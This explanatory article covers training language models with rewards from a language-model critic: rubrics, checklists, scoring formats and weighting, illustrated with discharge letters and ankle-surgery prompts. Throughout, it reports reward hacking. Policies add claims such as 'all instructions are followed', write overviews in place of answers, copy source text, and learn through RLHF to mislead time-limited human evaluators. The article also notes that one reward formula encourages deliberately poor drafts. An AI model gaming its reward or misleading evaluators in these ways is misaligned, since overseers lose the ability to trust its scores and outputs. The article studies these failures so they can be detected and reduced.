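# Reward from a Language Model Critic: Specifying Open-Ended Attributes and the Problem of Reward Hacking

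## How a language model comes to supply the reward

Reward from a language model critic steers a language model towards qualities that nobody can check against an answer key, such as being funny, plain, warm or medically sound. A user or developer describes the quality in words, a second language model answers questions about each output of the first, and a short program turns the answers into a number. Developers then use the number to train the first model or to pick the best of several outputs. The method is appealing largely because it is cheap and works with almost any description. Its main weakness is that the first model can get better at earning favourable answers without getting better at the quality itself.

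The training version uses reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can produce a different output on each try. Each output then receives a score. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over thousands of prompts. Researchers call the model under training the *policy* and the score the *reward*. Training has no other measure of which outputs are good, so any flaw in the reward affects what the policy learns.

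The source of the score depends on the task. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in programming, it can run the code against tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checkers avoid costly and noisy human opinion but work only where there is a correct answer to check against. An *open-ended task* has no such answer. Liu, Jin and colleagues, in *The Rules of the Game*, a 2026 survey of scoring criteria for language models, list writing, dialogue, planning and control of style as typical examples. A research report, for example, has to cover the question, draw on reliable sources, get its facts right and read clearly, but two good reports on the same question may have almost no sentences in common. An *attribute* is any quality of an output that a user or developer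 puts into words, such as "funny" or "plain".

### From one scorer per attribute to a general critic

Early rewards for generated text, used in translation, image captioning and summarization, counted the words an output shared with a human-written text. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that models learned to produce disfluent language that maximized the score.

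Other researchers built a separate scorer for each attribute. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with either a list of topic words or a tiny classifier. The scorer nudged the model's internal activations at every word towards, for example, positive sentiment. It was easy to build, but it covered one fixed attribute, and Dathathri and colleagues warned that steering of this kind, if nothing holds it in check, quickly yields unrealistic text that fools the classifier. They added a second pull towards what the unmodified model would have written. (*Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) later combined this sort of steering with a critic from reinforcement learning.)

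Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the policy itself, using human judgments as the scoring standard. Labellers picked which of four continuations of a passage best fitted a style, either positive or vividly descriptive. A *reward model*, a network trained to predict these choices, then scored the policy's outputs during training. With 5,000 choices for a style, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's about 86% of the time. Each new style required new labels and a new reward model.

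*NANO* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) used a much smaller batch of ratings. Two annotators rated sentences from 1 to 5 for how well each one fitted the annotator's own idea of "surprising", "very awesome" or "disgusting". They rated 64 sentences in four rounds of 16, and after each round *NANO* trained both the language model and its scorer on the ratings. This method can handle attributes that nobody could define in advance, such as whether one particular person finds a piece of news surprising. But the resulting scorer works only for that person and that attribute, so each new attribute requires new ratings and a newly trained scorer.

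A month after *NANO*, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, trained an assistant to be harmless using about ten principles written in plain English instead of the usual tens of thousands of human labels. In the first stage, a model answered prompts that people had designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, that model produced pairs of answers, and a language model picked the better of each pair according to a principle. These picks, together with human labels for helpfulness, were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. Anyone could read and edit the principles, but they affected the reward only through the preference model, so changing one meant collecting new comparisons and training the preference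 model again.

By 2023 researchers were dropping the intermediate model. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model, directly whether an agent's behaviour matched a user's description, and converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. The agents played small games or negotiated, and the descriptions covered attributes that are hard to write as a formula, such as a "versatile" negotiating style. In a game about splitting money, GPT-3 could label outcomes accurately after a single example with a short explanation. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32% on average.

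Gallego (2023), in *ZYN*, applied the same idea to text. The user writes a yes/no question, an instruction-following model reads the output and the question, and the reward is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". One test question was whether a film review focused on boring characters. Training raised the average reward on that question from 0.22 to 0.53, without a scorer trained for that attribute. A general question-answering model could now take the place of separate classifiers, and users could specify a new attribute by writing a question.

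### One turn of the loop

Suppose a hospital wants a model to write discharge letters that patients can follow. The steps run like this:

1. The developer describes the attribute: a letter that a person with no medical training can understand and act on.
2. The developer, or a language model working from the description, turns it into questions. Does the letter explain every medical term in it? Does it name the symptoms that should bring the patient back? Does it give a dose and a time for each medicine?
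3. The policy writes several letters for the same patient, say eight.
4. The critic reads each letter and answers each question, which makes 24 answers.
5. A program combines the answers into a score. With equal weights, a letter that earns two yeses out of three scores 0.67.
6. The developer uses the scores. In training, an algorithm such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) reinforces the letters that beat the average of the eight, and the loop returns to step 3 with another patient. In *best-of-n* selection, the system keeps the highest-scoring letter and leaves the policy's weights alone.

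The *critic*, also called a judge, verifier or grader, is the language model in step 4. Each question or requirement is a *criterion*, and the list of criteria for a prompt, usually with weights, is a *rubric*. A rubric made up of yes/no items is a *checklist*. The rubric is the standard, which the critic may apply well or badly.

A person does steps 1 and 2 once. The rest can run many thousands of times with nobody reading the letters.

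### Two ways for the score to go wrong

The score in step 5 is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the hospital's goal of patients understanding their letters. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, outputs with high scores tend to be good. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs of a kind the evaluator rarely saw in its own training, and the scores for those outputs come to depend on superficial features.

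Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the critic's score *J* for an output *y* to a prompt *x* as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the true quality, *B* is the critic's systematic bias and *ε* is random noise. Hacking occurs when the average of *B* rises over training while the average of *r*<sub>true</sub> stays flat or falls, though some definitions require true quality to fall. Noise matters less because random errors average out and don't push the policy in any particular direction. A bias towards confident-sounding letters, for example, pushes the policy to write more of them.

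Two different faults can produce that gap between score and quality. Suppose the policy starts writing "Contact us if your symptoms get worse" in its discharge letters. The second criterion calls for named symptoms, and this sentence names none. An inaccurate critic answers yes anyway because the letter mentions the subject. Marking a criterion as met when the output does not meet it is called *critic error*.

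Even a critic that makes no mistakes can reward a bad output. The policy might write a letter that explains every term, names every warning symptom and gives a dose and a time for each medicine, but runs to six pages and gets one of the doses wrong. The critic correctly answers yes on all three criteria, because none of them concerns length or accuracy, yet the patient is worse off than with a short letter that missed a point. These criteria have a *specification gap*, meaning they leave out something that matters, so an output can meet them all and still be worse than one that doesn't.

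*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and calls the two faults "verifier failure" and "rubric-design limitations". The distinction matters because a better critic helps with the first fault but may do nothing for the second, which needs a better rubric. The border is not perfectly sharp, since one could argue that a good critic should read "gives a dose" as "gives the right dose", which would make a wrong dose partly the critic's fault.

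Both critic error and specification gaps have occurred in real training runs. Early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of training models to follow instructions, had a problem of critic error alone. The policy began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its outputs, and the critic gave them undeserved credit. The summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, in which people judged the outputs, seem to have had both problems. Their policy became what they call a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source text. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, which is a specification gap. Some labellers may also have used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy, which would be an error in the judging.

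### The missing reference

Suppose the average score of the discharge letters rises from 0.6 to 0.9 over a training run. The rise could come from better letters or from reward hacking. A researcher can check answers to a mathematics problem against an answer key, but an open-ended attribute has no key. The researcher needs some other reference for true quality, and every candidate has faults.

People can supply the reward, but they often disagree about which text is best. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of the sentiment comparisons. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers whose judgments had trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting those labellers' quirks.

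People can also be fooled, and training can make this worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, with a reward model built from human preferences. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. After training with a general-purpose reward model, they approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after. Three minutes is short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and more time would presumably have helped. But Wen and colleagues found the problem because they had chosen tasks with an answer key. Without a key, the evaluators' judgments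 would have indicated that the model had improved.

The other common choice is a *reference judge* (some papers say "gold judge"), which is a stronger model, a panel of models or a person that grades the same outputs but gives no reward. Gallego had no ground truth for "focuses on boring characters", so he compared the critic's scores with ratings from a larger model, GPT-3.5, and found moderate to high rank correlations, between 0.53 and 0.69 across three attributes. Mahmoud and colleagues use three leading models from different companies and still describe the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Their panel members match human graders about as well as human graders match each other, which is only partly reassuring because human graders also disagree.

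A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes, but they may not always do so. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that judges with no reference answer share a blind spot wherever checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one, and that larger or more varied judges do not remove it. It proposes making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. That suits questions with a right answer, but it is much less clear how it would apply to a joke, because the judge's own joke is not a standard for measuring someone else's.

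Specification gaps are even harder to identify. Regrading the letters with a stronger critic and the same rubric cannot reveal a gap, because the omission is in the rubric. The researcher has to ask a judge for an overall verdict without the rubric, and that verdict depends on the judge's own idea of a good letter. If the judge prefers the shorter letters, the rubric may have left out brevity, or the judge may like short letters more than the hospital's patients do.

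## Writing an attribute down as questions

The hospital's goal of letters that patients can follow was written as three questions, and training with three different questions would have produced a different model. Developers must decide how many questions to write and whether to use the same ones for every prompt. In recent work, a language model usually writes the questions.

### One attribute, three wordings

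Suppose the attribute is "clear", and a patient who has just come out of a cast after ankle surgery asks why the foot turns red when it touches the floor. The prompt comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, a dataset of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. A developer could put "clear" to the critic in any of these forms:

| Form | What the critic answers |
|---|---|
| One holistic question | How clear is this reply, from 0 to 10? |
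| A fixed set for all prompts | Is it easy to read and understand? How well does it use simple, concise language? How well does it avoid ambiguous phrases? How clearly does it define technical terms? |
| A rubric for this prompt | Does it explain that gravity and altered circulation after surgery are the likeliest cause? Does it describe how blood pools in a lowered foot? Does it separate harmless redness from signs of a serious problem? |

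The fixed set is the "Clarity" block of a longer questionnaire in *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025). The last row paraphrases part of the RubricHub rubric for this patient.

A single question can cover anything that matters, including things nobody thought to list, but the critic has to interpret a word like "clear" each time. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a large critic that was asked for one overall score on a translation into Spanish and gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several scripts. When the critic separately judged whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, the correct translation scored 95.2 and the garbled string scored 0.

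A fixed set of questions specifies what the critic should look for, and a person can review it once for all prompts. However, questions general enough for every prompt cannot mention specifics such as gravity or ankles, so a simple, well-written reply that blames the wrong cause could pass all four clarity questions. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics at different levels of detail and found that those written for the specific query better distinguished good responses from deliberately poor ones. But a person cannot review 110,000 query-specific rubrics.

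### QA-LIGN: the same 167 questions for every prompt

Dineen and colleagues began with the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Two language models split these into 40 dimensions, such as "Clarity" and "Child Safety", and wrote 167 questions. The researchers lightly edited the questions and then kept them fixed. Forty-two of the questions are yes/no "gates" that catch outright violations, and the other 125 call for a letter grade from A to F. The critic can answer "NA" when a question does not apply.

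A program then pools the answers from the bottom up. If an output fails a gate, the whole dimension scores −1. Otherwise the dimension takes its lowest grade, with A worth 1, B 0.5, C 0.1, D −0.5 and F −1, so a reply that earns A, A and D for clarity scores −0.5. The average over a principle's dimensions is that principle's score *s*, and the three scores give the reward:

$$r = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

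The minimum is meant to stop a very helpful answer from making up for being harmful, but it is a looser cap than it looks. Harmlessness has 14 dimensions, and if all of them apply, a reply that fails one gate and is perfect on the other 13 still scores 0.86 on harmlessness.

Dineen and colleagues also use the same questions to train the policy to revise its own drafts. The policy writes a draft, a short reflection on the draft's weaknesses, and a revision. To teach this format, they built 500 examples in which the critic graded a draft, a model wrote a sentence or two of self-criticism about the lowest-scoring dimensions, and a safety-trained model supplied the revision. They then ran 100 steps of GRPO on 1,600 harmful requests. The critic scored each draft (*R*<sub>1</sub>) and revision (*R*<sub>2</sub>), and the final reward was their sum plus ten times any improvement, or minus any decline.

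That bonus gives the policy a reason to draft badly. When the revision beats the draft, the total reward is 11*R*<sub>2</sub> − 9*R*<sub>1</sub>. A perfect revision earns 20 if the draft was the worst possible, but only 2 if the draft was already perfect. Dineen and colleagues found that harmful drafts persisted after 100 steps. They expected longer training to fix this, but the formula gives some reason to expect the opposite.

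The tests were on the revisions, which became much safer. The starting model was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B tuned to comply with harmful requests. It also served as the critic, because safety-trained critics often refused to judge harmful text. The main comparison was with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward.

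| Measure (lower is better) | QA-LIGN, 100 steps | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, six standard safety tests | 18.7% | 34.9% | 18.4% |
| Unsafe replies, seven sets of jailbreak attacks | 51.8% | 67.3% | 43.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.67% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by about 4% over the starting model. These are good results for 100 steps, but they don't show that splitting the principles into questions caused the improvement, because the DPO models had no draft-and-revise stage and no run used the same critic with a single question.

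Dineen and colleagues also argue that the design resists reward hacking, because a policy would have to fool the critic on 167 separate checks at once. This seems too optimistic, because one model answers all 167 questions, and a single bias, such as a preference for a confident tone, could shift many answers together. Each principle's score is also an average, so a policy can raise its reward by fooling the critic on only a few dimensions. They acknowledge that a failure the questions don't cover may go unpunished, which is the specification gap again. The checks also take a lot of compute. With 16 prompts per step and five answers to each, the critic answers about 13,000 questions for the drafts and as many again for the revisions.

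### Checklists drawn from each instruction

Viswanathan and colleagues gave each prompt its own yes/no checklist and tried two ways of writing it. In the direct method, a model lists the instruction's requirements. In the candidate-based method, four small models of differing ability answer the instruction, then a larger model lists the ways those answers could fail and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

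The candidate-based method was better at avoiding compound criteria, which bundle several requirements into one question. In a manual check on 50 instructions, its checklists scored 90% for testing one thing at a time, compared with 68% for the direct method. The hospital's question about "a dose and a time for each medicine" is compound. If a letter gives every dose but no times, a strict critic gives no credit for the doses and a lenient one gives full credit. Neither answer identifies the half that needs fixing.

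Lists in a criterion are also difficult to grade. The RubricHub grading instructions require a reply to meet every part of a criterion, but it need not include every example after "such as". One item in the ankle rubric awards 10 points for listing warning signs "such as" severe pain, a cold foot and fever, so a reply that mentions only fever could arguably earn all 10.

In the checklist study, the critic scored each item from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. It scored each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a short program could check an item exactly, such as whether a certain word appears, they averaged the program's result with the critic's score. They used the weighted average over items to decide which of two answers was better, then trained the policy with DPO on the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

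They also trained a model using the same critic and prompts but a single overall score. The policy in both cases was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The first three tests below measure whether outputs obey stated constraints, and the last two are win rates on general requests.

| Test | Before training | Single overall score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
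| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

This is fairly direct evidence that the questions themselves help, since the single score made the model slightly worse on every test. The programs explain only part of the difference, because the checklist model still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them. The way the checklist was written also mattered. With direct checklists, the IFEval average fell slightly, to 76.9. The paper's title overstates the results a little, since a conventional reward model did worse on IFEval and FollowBench but reached 44.8 on AlpacaEval, far ahead of the checklist.

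Early runs also produced reward hacking, in which the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues dealt with this by adding one universal criterion, with the maximum weight, to every checklist. It requires the output to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and to match the tone the context calls for. This criterion is compound, although the checklists were designed to avoid compound criteria. Its use also suggests that prompt-specific criteria need some general ones alongside them.

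### Generating rubrics at scale

A rubric that a model writes from the prompt alone can make a critic less accurate than having no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this on JudgeBench, where the critic picks the better of two answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 55.6% of 350 pairs without a rubric and on 42.9% with a rubric written from the prompt alone, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. When the model writing the rubric had also seen sample answers, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

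RubricHub uses sample answers throughout, and builds each rubric in three stages:

1. A model sees the prompt, a reference answer and a list of principles for good criteria, such as testing one thing at a time, and writes a draft rubric.
2. Several models from different companies do the same, and a model merges their drafts, so that one model's blind spots matter less.
3. A model compares two of the best answers and adds stricter criteria that separate excellent from exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a demand that the code handle a particular edge case efficiently.

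The third stage matters because, under GRPO, when all eight letters in a group meet a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the policy's training.

Li and colleagues tested the stages by training Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model and grading it on HealthBench, an OpenAI test that marks medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 60.9 when trained with rubrics from a single plain request. Adding reference answers and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging then raised it to 65.0, and the stricter criteria raised it to 66.2. In another comparison, they kept the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, an earlier project, and replaced only its rubrics with their own, which raised the score from 47.7 to 62.1.

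After an extra round of training on high-scoring answers written by GPT-5.1, the model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. This doesn't show that its medical judgment is better overall, because HealthBench grades with rubrics and the model was trained on long medical rubrics. Creative writing improved less, perhaps because good fiction is harder to break down into a list of criteria than good medical advice. The fully trained model scored 70.4 in creative writing against 64.6 for Alibaba's own chat version, compared with 69.3 against 46.7 on HealthBench.

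Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, went back to writing rubrics from the prompt alone, which lets a developer prepare everything before training and reuse it. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics. To guard against bad ones, they had another model write small programs that check exact requirements such as length, and had the critic give each output a holistic score from 0 to 10. On RewardBench 2, a test of picking better answers, the rubric alone scored 77.0 and the holistic score alone 80.0. Combining the two raised the result to 84.7, and adding the programs raised it to 85.1.

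In training, the rubric worked better than the holistic score, even though the holistic score was better at ranking finished answers. A small model's result on WritingBench, a writing test, rose from 50.4 to 53.2 with the holistic score alone, to 57.9 with the rubric alone, and to 59.3 with all three signals. The checklist study found something similar. Conventional reward models were better than checklists at predicting which answer people prefer, but training with them produced models that did worse on several tests. Developers who choose a rubric by its accuracy on a ranking test may therefore choose the wrong one.

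### Criteria that count one thing twice

In the ankle rubric, explaining that gravity and circulation cause the redness is worth 10 points, and describing how blood pools in a lowered foot is worth 8. One good sentence about gravity could earn most or all of those 18 points. The RubricHub merging instructions make such overlaps likely because they have the model combine two criteria only when their meanings are identical. This keeps fine distinctions but also rewards the policy several times for the same content.

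Shen and colleagues try to remove overlap while adding detail. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, starts from a draft rubric and eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight satisfy a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. One filter discards new criteria that largely repeat existing ones. Another discards criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, on the assumption that such criteria reward worse answers. This second filter could also discard a sound criterion, such as brevity, on which the weak model happens to do well. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20.

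The reason for caring about overlap is statistical. Treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two answers is better. Let *μ* be the vector of how strongly each vote leans towards the right answer, *Σ* the covariance of the votes' errors and *w* the weights. In simplified form, Shen and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

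so a larger fraction means a lower bound on errors. Suppose there are *m* equally good criteria with equal weights, each with error variance *σ*², and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*. The fraction becomes

$$\frac{m\,\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,(1 + (m-1)\rho)}$$

With *ρ* = 0, twenty criteria carry twenty times as much information as one. With *ρ* = 0.5, they carry only 1.9 times as much, so a long rubric may contain much less information than its length suggests. The bound also assumes that every criterion tends to favor the better response, but the 42.9% result shows that generated criteria often don't.

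The full method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 73.3%. JudgeBench consists of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, so this gain is weak evidence about attributes like "warm". On PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers, the gain was smaller, from 67.1% to 73.7%.

Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics as training rewards. One small model's reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% with earlier rubrics. This increase is weak evidence because the reward is a proxy and each method calculates it from its own rubrics. The same model also gained 12.5 points on completeness and 5.5 on accuracy on HealthBench's hard subset, which is better evidence.

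### Weights without a justification

In the ankle rubric, a language model assigned 10 points to explaining the likely cause and 10 to listing the signs that need urgent care. A surgeon might well disagree with weighting them equally, since missing a blood clot is far worse than not knowing why a foot is red. When RubricHub merges two criteria with different weights, it keeps the higher weight, a convention with no particular argument behind it. Weng and colleagues say they did not study weighting rules.

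Shen and colleagues compared ways of weighting a rubric's points. On JudgeBench, equal weights gave 70.0%, weights chosen by a language model 72.4%, and weights corrected for correlation 73.3%. The last two differ by only about three pairs out of 350. The order was the same on the much larger PPE, at 71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%, so the effect is probably real but modest. Showing sample answers to the rubric's author made a much bigger difference than any choice of weights. Still, a weight that barely affects a ranking test could matter more in training, where the policy can learn over thousands of attempts which points are easiest to earn.

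Li and colleagues also tried negative weights, which subtract points for faults. Training without them gave a higher HealthBench score (66.2 against 63.2), apparently because critics judge negatively weighted criteria less accurately.

### People who change their minds as they read

All of these methods depend on someone knowing what they want before seeing the outputs, but Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't. They watched nine practitioners build checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked them out by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

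Some of the drift came from participants wanting to add criteria when they saw a kind of failure they hadn't imagined. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

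Participants could share a criterion but interpret it differently. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, and another meant that it should extract "Nike" without the symbol. The software gave both the same check, a search for the "#" character, which suited only the second. One participant thought it was "hard to know until you see it."

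The study was small, with nine people in sessions of about an hour. More time might have settled some of these questions, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it would settle all of them, because people's criteria depended on the outputs they had seen, and new outputs keep arriving. Training makes this worse because it is meant to change the outputs. A hospital that has only seen two-page letters has little reason to write a criterion about length, and the first six-page letter may appear only after thousands of training steps. Some researchers therefore revise the rubric during training.

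## Turning the answers into a training reward

GRPO needs one number for each output. A critic can supply it in several forms, which differ in how finely they separate similar outputs and how much compute they use. A rubric produces several answers that also have to be added up, and their weights can determine whether a false output scores higher than a true one.

### From an answer to a number

Suppose the policy has written eight discharge letters for one patient, and the critic has to judge how plain they are. A program could get a number for each letter in any of these ways:

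| Format | What the program records | Example for one letter | Critic calls for eight letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1 for "Yes", 0 for "No" | "Yes" gives 1 | 8 per criterion |
| Probability of "Yes" | The critic's probability of "Yes" relative to "No" | 0.6 against 0.2 gives 0.75 | 8 per criterion |
| Rating | The number the critic writes | 7 out of 10 | 8 |
| Expected rating | The sum of each score times its probability | 10% on 5, 60% on 7 and 30% on 8 gives 7.1 | 8 |
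| Win rate | The share of the other letters that this one beats | 5 wins out of 7 gives 0.71 | 28 |

A yes/no verdict is the easiest to check by hand, but a single verdict sorts the eight letters into only two piles. The probability is finer. A program reads the critic's probabilities for the two possible answers and ignores all other words:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

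Gallego's *ZYN* used this as a reward in 2023, and *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) applies the same formula to judging agents on long tasks. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines a similar pair of rewards for reinforcement learning, in which the critic outputs 1 or 0 and the reward is either that digit or a score based on its probability. The probability measures the critic's confidence that a letter is plain, not how plain the letter is. A policy can therefore raise the score by removing whatever lowered that confidence, without necessarily making the letter plainer.

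Critics often give two answers the same rating, even on a scale of about ten points. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had critics rate each answer in a pair from 1 to 9. The most likely rating was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and in 35% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A 99-point scale cut Llama's ties to 24% but slightly increased GPT-4o's.

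The expected rating breaks most of these ties, because two letters can share a most likely rating of 7 while the critic leans towards 8 for one and towards 5 for the other. On the tied pairs, the expected rating picked the better answer about 70% of the time. Wang, Zhang and Choi found it more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of the 120 cases they tested. Asking the critic for a brief explanation first often reduced accuracy. After explaining, the critic put most of the probability on one number, so the expected rating added little. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, fell from 79.3% without an explanation to 72.7% with one. (Critics trained to reason at length are a different case.) In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores based on probabilities usually beat the most likely rating, but the best range of scores varied with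 the critic and dataset.

Small critics may hold more information than their written verdicts or probabilities show. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a critic's internal activations and predicts whether GPT-4o would mark a criterion as met. They tested it on science answers with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. On an agreement score where 1 is perfect, the model's written verdicts scored 0.44, its probabilities 0.45 and the probe 0.84. The probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, since fine-tuning the model on such labels raised the score of its written verdicts only to 0.71.

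### What comparisons cost

Win rates avoid the question of what a 7 means, because the critic only has to decide which of two outputs is better. For a group of *G* outputs,

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of other outputs that output } i \text{ beats}}{G - 1}$$

Comparing every pair in a group of *G* outputs takes *G*(*G* − 1)/2 comparisons, so the number grows roughly with the square of the group size. Eight outputs take 28 comparisons and sixteen take 120. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used 64 outputs per question, which would take 2,016 comparisons. A text's position in the prompt can also bias the critic, and asking about each pair in both orders to counter this doubles the number of comparisons.

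In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies both ways and found that win rates took about six times as long as expected ratings on the same hardware. Win rates also don't show whether the policy is improving, because the average within a group is always one half, however good or bad the outputs are. The researchers had to track progress by comparing the policy with GPT-4o.

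A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled eight research reports, paired them off, and gave each winner a point and a place in the next round. Each tournament took seven comparisons, and they ran several with new pairings. The policy was a small Qwen model with access to web search, and the critic was a Qwen model about ten times its size. The untrained policy scored 32.1 out of 100 on Deep Research Bench, a test of report writing.

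| Reward | Critic calls per prompt | Training time | Score after first pass through the data | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 8 | about 11 hours | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Win rate against all seven others | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 | 55.0 |

The time in the first row is an average over several methods that score each report separately, and all the times correspond to the first set of scores. Comparisons seem to have helped a lot, but the finer differences are less reliable because each row comes from a single training run, and three tournaments scored higher than four after the first pass but lower after the second. The same Qwen critic both supplied the rewards and graded the test.

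Counting calls underestimates how long comparing reports takes. A single tournament took one call fewer than scoring the reports separately, yet the run lasted 60 hours instead of 11, presumably because each call involves reading two long reports and each round has to wait for the one before.

### Adding up a rubric

A rubric can give positive weights to desired properties and negative ones to faults. The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use adds the weights of the desired criteria that the output meets to the absolute weights of the faults that it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the absolute weights:

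$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the critic judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The result lies between 0 and 1. A developer can also set *g<sub>k</sub>* to the probability of "Yes", as Xie and colleagues do with their probe.

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about adding ibuprofen. Answer A explains in plain words that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, but doesn't say when to seek care. Answer B gives the same explanation and lists the warning signs, but also falsely claims that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk.

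| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the interaction | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to seek care | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain wording | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| States a falsehood | −4 | No | Yes |
| **Points** | 14 in total | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 |
| **Reward** | | 11/14 = 0.79 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

Answer A scores only slightly higher than B. If the critic misses B's falsehood, B gets all 14 points and scores 1.0 because of critic error. If the rubric has no item about falsehoods, the total weight drops to 10, and A scores 0.7 while B scores 1.0. B's higher score then comes from a specification gap, since the critic made no mistake.

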